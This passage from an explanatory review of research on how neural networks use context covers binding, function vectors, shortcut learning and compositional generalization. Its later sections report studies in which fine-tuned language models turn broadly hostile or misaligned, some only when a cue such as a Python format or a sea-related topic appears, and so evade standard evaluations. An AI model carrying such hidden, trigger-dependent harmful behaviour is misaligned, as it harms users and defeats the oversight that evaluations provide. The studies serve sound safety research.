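The answer will be jam if these activations encode "second group", ale if they encode "the group with Ann", and pie if they point to the word "pie" itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The reflexive mechanism is useful because a transformer can't pass information backwards in the text. In "Tim loves tea", nothing about tea can reach the token "Tim", so a model asked who loves tea needs another way to find him.

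All nine models tested, with 2 to 72 billion weights, mixed the three mechanisms. In Gemma-2-2B with 20 groups, position dominated for the first and last groups but explained only about 20% of the answers for the middle ones, where the signal spread over neighbouring groups. A formula combining the three mechanisms predicted output probabilities that had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability.

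With about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The lexical mechanism also weakened. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long prompts.

Two papers from 2026 located some of these signals more precisely. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* found order and lexical signals in the queries and keys of attention heads, where they can determine what a head attends to. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* studied entities with several attributes each and found a grid in the activations, with one axis for the entity and one for the relation. Moving the activations to another cell changed the attribute the model named.

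An attribute can also be true only in a certain setting. A door may be red in a painting and green in reality, so the right answer depends on which one the question is about. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports a signal for the setting that is distinct from the entity's label. Interventions on this signal affected the answer and carried over between types of setting, but they only partially separated the setting from the attribute.

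### Function vectors and task vectors

Copying and binding both retrieve something from the prompt. A prompt can also give examples of a task without containing the answer. For example, after "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", the model should produce "dirty".

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the activations that represent a task demonstrated by examples in the prompt. They first recorded each attention head's average output at the last token of prompts that demonstrate the task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent task, and replaced the output of one head at a time with its recorded average. A head scored highly if this made the right answer more likely. In the model GPT-J, they chose the 10 highest-scoring of 448 heads. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads'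 average outputs for that task.

They then gave the model a single word with no examples and added the vector to its activations about a third of the way through the layers. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8in Llama 2 70B, counting only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", with various words in place of x, it gave the opposite 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it. Adding the vector in late layers had little effect, which suggests that it triggers further computation rather than containing the answer.

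*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) introduced a similar method at about the same time. The method uses the whole residual stream at the last token as a "task vector", without selecting attention heads.

Induction heads and function-vector heads became rival explanations of in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared them in 12 models with up to 7 billion weights. Ablating either group reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt. But heads that score highly as one type also tend to score fairly highly as the other, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test without ablating the top 2% of heads of the other type. In models with more than a billion weights, ablating induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still reduced it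 a lot.

This is compatible with the 2022 result because the two studies measured different things. On the 2022 measure, which compares the 500th token with the 50th, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models, although the gap narrowed with size. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000, and many function-vector heads had started as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one, but they did not test this by suppressing induction heads during training.

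The balance between induction heads and function-vector heads also depends on how a model is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studied models that gain layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly. Both relied more on induction heads than a standard model did. But in all three, ablating function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than ablating induction heads did.

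A single task vector can fail to carry a contextual rule. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successful if it works about as well as the examples and better than no examples. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a class of tasks on which task vectors fail this test. One is swapping the case of a letter, so that "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". The rule is contextual because the case of the input decides the direction of the change. Llama-7B was always right with ten examples. With a task vector, its accuracy was 91% and 99% on the two directions separately, but only 55% on the combined task. There it usually produced the right letter but chose the case more or less at random.

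Dong and colleagues conjecture that a task vector acts like one example blended from all those in the prompt. With a single example that pairs x₁ with y₁, a simplified transformer can only map an input x to (x₁·x)y₁, which is always a multiple of y₁. If the mapping turns x into y and y back into x, both must be multiples of y₁, so y = kx for some number k. Then x = ky = k²x, so k is 1 or −1, and y must be either x or −x.

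The results in Llama-7B fit this prediction. Task vectors did well at copying (98%) and fairly well at opposites (73%, against 83% with examples), but poorly at translating in both directions or switching between singular and plural. The proof covers only the simplified model.

Using more vectors helps a little. Dong and colleagues inserted a separate vector at each arrow in a prompt with four examples, which raised Llama-13B's accuracy on two-way tasks from 70.4% with one vector to 72.5%. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) found that vectors computed for each question also outperformed a fixed one, which suggests that part of what the examples contribute can't be summarized before the model sees the question.

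### Symbol-like processing

Some rules do not depend on what the tokens mean. In an ABA sequence, the third token repeats the first, and in an ABB sequence it repeats the second. Given "dog cup dog, pen sky pen, hat log", the next word should be "hat". In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama3-70B on such sequences of random tokens. After two examples, the model was right 95% of the time.

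One proposal is that the model works in three stages. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within each example and mark the last token with its role, A or B. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the roles in earlier examples to predict the next role. In later layers, retrieval heads find the token with that role in the unfinished example.

The main test uses an ABA prompt that ends in "hat log" and an ABB prompt that ends in "log hat". The right answer to both is "hat", which has role A in the first prompt and role B in the second. Moving the activations of the middle heads from the second prompt to the first should change the answer to "log" if they represent the role, but leave it as "hat" if they represent the word itself. The move shifted the output towards "log", as expected if they represent the role. Ablating any of the three groups of heads quickly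 reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero, while ablating other heads in the same layers did so only after nearly all were removed.

The symbolic induction heads were largely the same as the function-vector heads (the scores had a correlation of 0.82), but they overlapped little with ordinary induction heads (a correlation of 0.13). So in some tasks, a function vector may be a prediction about which role comes next.

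Yang and colleagues see this as a step towards resolving the old debate over whether reasoning requires symbols, but one model and two very simple rules are limited evidence for that. The roles were also not fully abstract, since the activations of the first two groups of heads still carried some information about the particular tokens. This might help explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others. Separate tests of behaviour are needed to measure how accurately models follow less familiar rules.

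### Models that compress the prompt

A transformer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so it can return to any of them, but each new token takes more computation as the text grows. State space models, such as Mamba, instead compress the text into a running state of fixed size. At each step, a gate shrinks the old state, and the more it shrinks the state, the faster earlier context fades.

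*On the Importance of Gating* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects what a model learns. In its simplest task, each prompt lists items with labels of +1 or −1, and the model must give the label of one of them. Each item has a usual label, but with probability ε the prompt shows the opposite label, which is then the right answer. A model can memorise the usual labels in its weights and be right most of the time, or read the label from the prompt and always be right.

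Let α be the share of an item's signal that survives until the question, and P the number of items. At the start of training, the tendency to retrieve grows faster than the tendency to memorise by a factor of

Pα² / ((1 − 2ε)(1 + α)²)

With 100 items and ε = 0.1, this factor is about 14 if half the signal survives but only 0.28 if 5% survives, so a strongly gated model memorises first. It eventually learns to retrieve, but the delay grows roughly in proportion to 1/α, and α shrinks exponentially with the distance between the item and the question.

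Weak gating causes a different problem in long prompts, because irrelevant items also stay in the state. Without fading, the error rate is about Φ(−√(d/L)), where d is the number of entries in an item's vector, L is the number of irrelevant items and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 100, the error rate is about 2% with 25 irrelevant items and 46% with 10,000, which is close to guessing. Strong gating removes most of this noise, but the model can then retrieve only items near the end of the prompt.

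Tong and colleagues found both effects in larger experiments, where they trained Mamba models on lists of up to 512 pairs. Memorising alone gives 43% accuracy on this task. When the questions were about early pairs, weakly gated models learned to retrieve the answers, but the most strongly gated models still did no better than memorising by the end of training. When the questions were about late pairs, strongly gated models did better than weakly gated ones on lists longer than those in training.

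In a more realistic task, the models had to choose a software tool from a list in the prompt. Weaker gating made them moderately more accurate and less likely to call tools not on the list. But gating strength had no clear effect on how well they handled longer lists, so only one side of the trade-off appeared in this task.

### Different mechanisms for different prompts

In the experiments on binding, function vectors and ABA sequences, changing a signal changed the answer as predicted, so language models do use such signals. But a signal that controls the answer in one kind of prompt may not do so in another. Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model did not use binding IDs and linked each pair more directly. The same model can also represent a task in more than one way. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identified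 "lexical task heads" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that represent the task, and few of them were function-vector heads.

The same task can have different function vectors when the prompt format changes. Todd and colleagues found that their vectors still worked, though less reliably, when they changed the prompt's punctuation and layout. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) made larger changes, from open questions to multiple choice and from English to other languages. A task's vectors from open and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different tasks in the same format were much more alike than vectors for the same task in those two formats.

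The difference changed the vectors' effects. Opiełka and colleagues gave this model a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations and ended with "salty". A vector for opposites taken from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts made the beginnings of French words for the opposite more likely, and the vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

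The researchers also looked for heads whose activations reflected the task regardless of format. Vectors built from these heads favoured "sweet" in all three cases, with gains of 35 to 54 points, but generally had weaker effects than function vectors when the formats matched. In each of the four models tested, the two methods had at most 4 of their top 20 heads in common. The heads that represent a task most consistently across prompts are therefore mostly different from those that drive the answer.

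## Does training teach the intended condition, or another that fits the same data?

A network can use a context signal to compute its answer and still have learned the wrong condition. If two cues agree on every training example, as a and b did for the network that copied a, the data don't determine which cue the network should use.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to use their location. Shape would have fitted the training images equally well, and so would the number of white pixels, since the moons were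 smaller than the stars. The network's design also mattered, because a convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, could not have learned this shortcut.

A model can also learn to rely on another cue instead of the context variable. A robot trained on several tasks needs an instruction to know which one to do. But if each task has its own typical scene in the training data, the robot can identify the task from the scene and ignore the instruction. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) gives a reason to expect this in practice, proving that shortcuts arise when a dataset combines smaller ones that have little variety and differ greatly from each other. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) tests for the problem by pairing the instruction for one task with the scene of another and counting how often the robot attempts the task that matches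 the scene.

### What happens when the correlation breaks

Real data usually contain some exceptions. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. Suppose a training set has 100 pictures of cows and 100 of camels:

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 95 | 5 |
| Camels | 5 | 95 |

The rule "cow if there is grass, camel if there is sand" gets 190 of the 200 pictures right. A rule based on the animal gets all 200 right if the animal is always recognisable, but perhaps only 180 if some pictures are unclear. The next table shows each rule's error as the backgrounds change.

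| Pictures with the usual background | Background rule | Animal rule, all animals clear | Animal rule, 1 in 10 misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| 92% | 8% | 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 95% | 0% | 10% |

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) works out what a simple classifier learns in such cases. The classifier adds a weighted intended cue to a weighted shortcut, and training penalizes large weights. Even if the intended cue is always right, the classifier gives the shortcut some weight, but less than the intended cue. With a weight of 2 on the animal and 1 on the background, for example, a cow on sand scores 2 − 1 = 1, which is still on the cow side. The classifier therefore makes no errors on any background, even though it uses the shortcut.

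If the intended cue is sometimes wrong, the classifier follows the shortcut alone whenever the shortcut is more reliable in training, as in the table, where the shortcut is right 95% of the time and the intended cue 90%. The classifier can still do well on new data if the shortcut remains reliable there. In one of Li's examples, the intended cue is right 77.5% of the time in training and the shortcut 90%. On new data where the shortcut is right 85% of the time, following it gives an error of 15%, compared with 22.5% for the intended cue. On data where the shortcut is right only 35% of the time, the same classifier has an error of 65%.

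A good score on an out-of-distribution test is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the intended rule, unless the test breaks the correlation in question. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found the same problem in models that answer questions about a text. On some commonly used test datasets, how models ranked by accuracy was largely independent of how much they relied on known shortcuts.

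### Why training favours some cues

A network can come to rely on a cue because it is easy to extract, even when another cue is more reliable. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). The experiments used synthetic data with two cues and varied both properties. The intended cue was right 90% of the time. When the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times as strong, networks relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would. This bias grew with the number of layers. Linear networks showed little of it, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce it.

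The same thing happened with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the larger shape even when the smaller one was more reliable. This may help explain why image classifiers often use backgrounds, which tend to fill more of a picture than the object.

Another explanation is that training favors simple rules. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) counts a rule as a shortcut only if it has a shorter description than the intended rule. Choosing the shortest rule that fits the training data is a good strategy for new data of the same kind, because short rules are less likely to fit by accident. On other kinds of data, the chosen rule can fail because it relies on a pattern that held only in training.

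Networks also learn common cues faster. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses a theory of very wide networks in which the error along each pattern in the data shrinks during training as e^(−ηλt), where t is the training time, η is the step size and λ is larger for patterns that dominate the data. If λ is ten times as large for the background as for the animal, the animal error is still at 63% of its starting value when the background error has fallen to 1%.

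Training for longer would not necessarily remove the preference. Lim and colleagues analysed a linear network trained on examples that form clusters, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. If the centres of the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, the final weight on a cluster's direction is

w = πm / (S + πm²)

for one class, and the negative of this for the other. Here π is the cluster's share of the examples, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and S is the average variance within clusters. Take m = 1 and S = 0.5. Cows on grass make up 47.5% of the examples in the table above, which gives a weight of 0.49. Cows on sand make up 2.5%, which gives 0.05. If S were 0, both weights would be 1. The rare cluster loses influence because the examples within each cluster vary, and a linear network that fits all of them as well as possible gives priority to the common ones.

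This is consistent with the finding that linear networks show little bias, because Hermann and colleagues measured bias relative to the best possible classifier, and the weights that Lim and colleagues derived are already the best linear fit to unbalanced data. So part of the preference for shortcuts comes from the data, and nonlinear networks can add to it. Lim and colleagues also found that the preference can persist when a training method limits the margin, the distance between the examples and the decision boundary. Earlier work had mainly attributed the preference to the tendency of training to maximise this margin.

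### Failure without a misleading correlation

A background can cause errors even if it is unrelated to the right answer in training. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves this for networks with one layer of ReLU units. In the paper's data, core features indicate the class perfectly, while background features have the same distribution in both classes. The network still learns the background features, though they don't help it predict the class.

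The cause is that ReLU units come to respond mostly to one class. When a unit that responds to cows is active on a cow picture, training shifts its weights towards everything in that picture, including the background. The unit outputs zero for most camel pictures, so they don't change its weights, and the shift towards cow backgrounds builds up. If the unit were equally active on camel pictures, training would shift its weights away from the backgrounds in them by about the same amount, and the changes would cancel. Linear units are active for both classes, and Zhang and colleagues proved that linear networks do not have this problem.

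The background does no harm while it stays as it was in training. Suppose the unit has weight 1 on both features. A core feature of 0.6 and a background feature of 0.5 give a total of 1.1. If the background feature changes to −0.7, the total is −0.1, so the unit outputs zero and the information about the cow is lost too. In the proof, background values in the test data have the opposite sign from those in training, which is a more severe change than a new pairing of familiar animals and backgrounds.

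Experiments suggest that misleading correlations are not the whole explanation in larger networks either. Zhang and colleagues trained new image networks to reproduce the activations of pretrained ones that cope well with unfamiliar images. The new networks did about as well as the pretrained ones on familiar images, but on unfamiliar versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the pretrained ones. Any misleading correlations in the pretrained activations should have affected the new and pretrained networks similarly. The larger networks also had units that responded mainly to a few classes, as the theory requires, but this is only indirect evidence that feature contamination caused the gap.

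### Retraining the last layer

A network that uses a shortcut may still have learned the intended cue. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* with Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of the birds had the matching background. The researchers trained a network in the usual way, then replaced its last layer with one trained on a small set in which every combination of bird type and background was equally common. They left all other weights unchanged.

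Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On a task of recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men, accuracy on the worst group rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The method also helped with two language tasks, though less. But average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell by about four percentage points on both image tasks.

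A network trained without any pictures of birds on the wrong background classified only 38.4% of the worst group correctly, but 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Its original last layer could therefore already use the shape of the bird, but gave the background more weight when the two conflicted. The output for a whole picture was close to the sum of the outputs for the bird alone and the background alone.

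This network represented the intended cue but did not apply it reliably. The new last layer is in effect a probe that produces the network's output, so a successful probe here also repairs the network. Pretraining on ImageNet may have supplied much of the network's knowledge of birds, but Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without it. They used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. When the halves always matched in training, networks scored 0% on the worst group of mismatched images. A new last layer could usually still recover the harder cue. The exception was when the bottom half showed a car or a truck, where a new last layer worked well only if at least 1% of the training images were mismatched.

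Retraining the last layer also only partly corrected another well-known shortcut, classifying objects by texture instead of shape. When texture and shape conflicted, a standard network followed shape 21% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81%.

Later tests of last-layer retraining found more problems. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the data had a coloured patch beside them, but none of the malignant ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64% to 86%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94% to 78%. Overall accuracy fell slightly.

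Le and colleagues also looked at which parts of an image activated individual units. Some units responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch. Others responded to the lesion in images without a patch, but to the patch in images that had one. A new last layer can use or ignore such a unit, but it can't separate the two cues inside it. These observations come from a few example images. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) later examined more types of network and found that they only partially separate shortcuts from other features, and that the degree of separation depends on the network's design.

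Last-layer retraining can repair a rule, but it also requires someone to first identify the shortcut and collect examples where that shortcut fails.

### When the background should count

Most of this research treats the background as something to ignore, but an object's surroundings are useful evidence when the object is blurred or partly hidden. A white smudge on a desk in front of a monitor is probably a keyboard. Whether to use the background therefore depends on how clear the object is, which is itself a contextual rule.

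Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, tested whether the same network can ignore the background when it is misleading and use it when it helps. They put objects from ten classes on ten coloured backgrounds, with a usual colour for each class. One test used clear objects on the wrong backgrounds, and the other used distorted objects, for example with blur or artificial fog, on the usual backgrounds. A network with standard training was right 29% of the time on the first test and 95% on the second. A network that used only the background would get everything right on the second test, so the 95% does not show that this network used the background flexibly.

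Across 170 networks trained in different ways, those that were more accurate with the wrong backgrounds tended to be less accurate with distorted objects (correlation −0.94). The correlation was −0.88 for another 170 networks trained on objects in natural scenes. Methods designed to make networks ignore misleading backgrounds improved accuracy on clear objects but usually reduced it on distorted ones.

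A network could do well on both tests without a separate switch. Suppose a clear object contributes 3 units of evidence for its class, a blurred one 0.2, and the background 1. By adding up the evidence, the network would classify a clear object correctly despite a misleading background, and would follow the background when the object is blurred. This works only if the network keeps object and background evidence separate and gives the object more weight. Ying and colleagues found that measures of these two properties, together with ordinary accuracy and the training method, explained 96% of the variation in average accuracy on the two tests with coloured backgrounds and 87% with natural scenes.

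They also changed the activations directly, making the directions for objects and backgrounds overlap in networks trained on natural scenes. This reduced accuracy on clear objects by 18% of its previous value and raised accuracy on distorted objects by 6%. The result supports the idea that separating the directions affects accuracy, but also shows that less separation can help when the background always correctly indicates the object.

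Finally, Ying and colleagues added training images of objects on random backgrounds, and images of backgrounds alone, which the network had to classify by background. With coloured backgrounds, this raised accuracy on clear objects from 29% to 43% and lowered it on distorted objects from 95% to 92%. With natural scenes, both accuracies rose by about two points or less. The trade-off eased somewhat, but the networks still misclassified most clear objects on the wrong backgrounds.

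### Narrow training with broad effects

A language model can learn a much broader condition than the intended one. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment. On a selected set of these questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned (in conflict with the values its developers intended), compared with 0% before fine-tuning. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

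The answers to the 6,000 training requests fit more than one rule. A model could learn to write insecure code when someone asks for code, or to be harmful to users in general. A control experiment suggests that the apparent intention behind the answers affects which rule a model learns. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, for purposes such as teaching, training on the same code did not lead to misaligned answers on the standard questions.

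What the model learned before fine-tuning also seems to matter. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment varied widely between questions. The activations a question produced before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answer would be afterwards.

The effect is also stronger when a question resembles the training data. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when they asked the model to format its answers as Python code. Some models that had seemed unaffected also gave misaligned answers in this format. The models had therefore learned a condition that was broader than the programming task and partly based on format.

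### Misalignment that depends on a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that adding harmless examples to the training data, which show the model when not to be harmful, often leaves the harmful behaviour in place under a narrower condition. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish was fish. The models gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when the questions mentioned fishing or the sea, some of the answers were misaligned, even though the questions had nothing to do with recipes.

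The table shows results from several such experiments. The first row is for a single question, while the others are averages over a standard set of eight.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Cue in the test | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | "fishing trip" instead of "road trip" | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | answer as a Python string | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
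| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | answer as a Python string | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | answer as a Python string | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | question presented as class material | near 0% | 7.1% |

The harmless examples rule out the rule "always be harmful", but not "be harmful when the prompt looks like the bad examples". The model also did not learn the narrowest rule that fits the data, which would have affected only recipes or code. The results also qualify the control experiment on insecure code for teaching, where the standard questions had shown no misalignment because they did not resemble the training prompts. For GPT-4o, however, the same test with class material gave only 0.3% misalignment.

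As the fourth row shows, extensive training on harmless examples removed most of the effect when it followed training on the insecure code. The experiments are small and artificial, but they show how standard evaluations can miss a behaviour. A model may score 0% on ordinary questions either because it lacks the behaviour or because the questions lack the cue that triggers it.

### Changing the condition on purpose

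If a behaviour can depend on a cue in the prompt, developers can try to choose the cue. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it when the model is in use. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model often answered in Spanish, but without the capitals.

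The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts for insecure code and two other datasets. The models still learned the narrow task, but they gave far fewer misaligned answers when tested without the instruction.

The proposed explanation is that the instruction leaves the model with less to learn. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.001 under an ordinary prompt and 0.9 when told to speak Spanish. Training typically minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, which is 6.9 in the first case and only 0.1 in the second. With the instruction, there is little pressure to make Spanish more likely in general. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) puts this in a formula. For an answer y to a question x, it measures

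A = log p(y | x, with instruction) − log p(y | x, without instruction),

which is how much of the answer the instruction already explains. In the example, A is 6.8.

The content of the instruction matters, as this account predicts. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction mentioning subtle errors in the code reduced misalignment, but a similar one that didn't mention them did not. However, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites later work by Riché and Warncke, who attribute part of the benefit to using any fixed prompt in training. It also cites evidence that the method gives only partial protection in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards and can find ways to earn them without doing the task properly.

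Restoring the training instruction can also bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that leads it to claim to be Hitler when a question has a certain format. After ordinary fine-tuning, it made this claim 31% of the time. They then trained models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models almost never made the claim without a system prompt, which is text that a developer places before a conversation. With the training instruction as the system prompt, they made it nearly 100% of the time.

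"Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the claim back in many cases. The models seem to have learned a condition that depends partly on the instruction's wording, regardless of its meaning. The results varied greatly between training runs, and a different instruction produced a condition that only very similar prompts could trigger.

In one test, the condition became narrower when a model was trained on its own answers, which is closer to how developers use the method in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do so. When GPT-4.1 had written the wrong answers itself, 11.6% of its later answers to other questions were misaligned under the exact instruction, and none were under a harmless variant or an opposite instruction. When another model had written them, 21.6% were misaligned under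 the exact instruction.

Two papers try to control the condition more precisely. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marks unwanted behaviour with a special token that does not occur in ordinary text. Prompts that negated the token or replaced it with English synonyms still often triggered the behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds examples of good behaviour under many other prompts, including some that directly negate the training instruction. These examples break the correlation between the instruction's wording and the behaviour, much as pictures of cows on sand break the correlation between cows and grass.

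### Training on reasons

Developers face the opposite problem when they train a model to behave well, because they want the behaviour to apply as widely as possible. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared ways of doing this in experiments on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Training on cases similar to those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved the score on that test, but not the results of separate audits. Such cases fit both the rule "behave well" and the rule "behave well in stories like these".

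The effects of other kinds of training generalized further. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the fictional test fell almost to zero. Documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped, as did stories about AI systems that behave well. Advising a person looks quite different from facing a dilemma oneself, so the improvement is hard to explain by similarity between training and test. But this was only one test, and some other cue might still bring the misbehaviour back.

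These successes may not be typical. Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Fine-tuning on insecure code, by contrast, affected answers about boredom and marriage. The apparent breadth of training examples is therefore a poor guide to how widely a model will apply what it learns from them.

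## Do learned rules hold for new combinations and longer inputs?

A network that has learned the intended condition may still fail on combinations missing from its training. Someone who knows what "jump" and "twice" mean can follow "jump twice" without having heard it before. This ability is called compositional generalization, and researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether neural networks have it.

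### The argument over systematicity

Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this example to argue that the mind is not a neural network. They called the property systematicity, meaning that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think its variants. They pointed out that, unlike a native speaker, a tourist who memorises a phrase book might know how to say that it's raining but not that the cat is on the mat, because each phrase is a separate item.

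If thoughts consist of symbols, both thoughts about John contain the same parts, and the rule that combines them works for any parts of the right type, so anyone who can think one can also think the other. A network, however, learns whatever associations its training supports, and it could learn one of the two sentences without the other. The theory that minds are networks would then not explain why people don't have such gaps. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma: networks that can't explain systematicity are inadequate as a theory of the mind, and networks that explain it by implementing a symbol system are not an alternative to one.

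Smolensky (1988), in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, replied that a network's representations can have parts that are not fixed symbols. As an example, he took a network's activity for a cup with coffee and subtracted its activity for an empty cup. The remainder represents coffee, but it includes features such as brown liquid touching porcelain. Doing the same with a can of coffee would give a different remainder. Smolensky argued that these patterns for coffee, though not identical, are alike enough for the network to treat coffee similarly in each setting.

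In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, he also described how a network can record who does what. It multiplies each feature of an item by each feature of its role, then adds the resulting patterns for all the items. Suppose John is (1, 2), the girl is (3, 1), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). Four units then represent "John loves the girl" as (4, −2, 3, 1) and "the girl loves John" as (4, 2, 3, −1). No unit stands for John alone, but his features can be recovered from the first pattern using the lover role. Multiplying each half of the pattern by (1, 1), adding the two numbers in each half and dividing by 2 gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which are John's features.

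In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) wrote that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, if valid, would prove something that can be shown to be false. He also wrote that they had underestimated how much distributed representations differ from networks with one unit per concept.

Networks can represent both sentences, so the open question is what they learn without special design. Fodor and Pylyshyn's view would gain support if trained networks handled some combinations but failed on close variants, or succeeded only when someone built in symbol-like structure. Smolensky's view would gain support if ordinary networks extended a rule to all its variants while their representations of the parts still varied with context. The attention heads in Llama3-70B that signalled a token's role but kept traces of the token itself fit his description. A few successes would not settle the original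 dispute, because Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why people never have such gaps, not whether a network can avoid them.

### Tests with artificial languages

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this question in 2018 with SCAN, a set of about 20,000 commands and the actions they require. "Jump twice", for example, requires the output JUMP JUMP. Recurrent networks got over 99% of new commands right when the training examples were a random sample. In a harder test, the training examples included "jump" only as a command by itself, but included other verbs in many combinations. The best network got about 1% of the new commands with "jump" right. When the test commands required longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best accuracy was about 21%.

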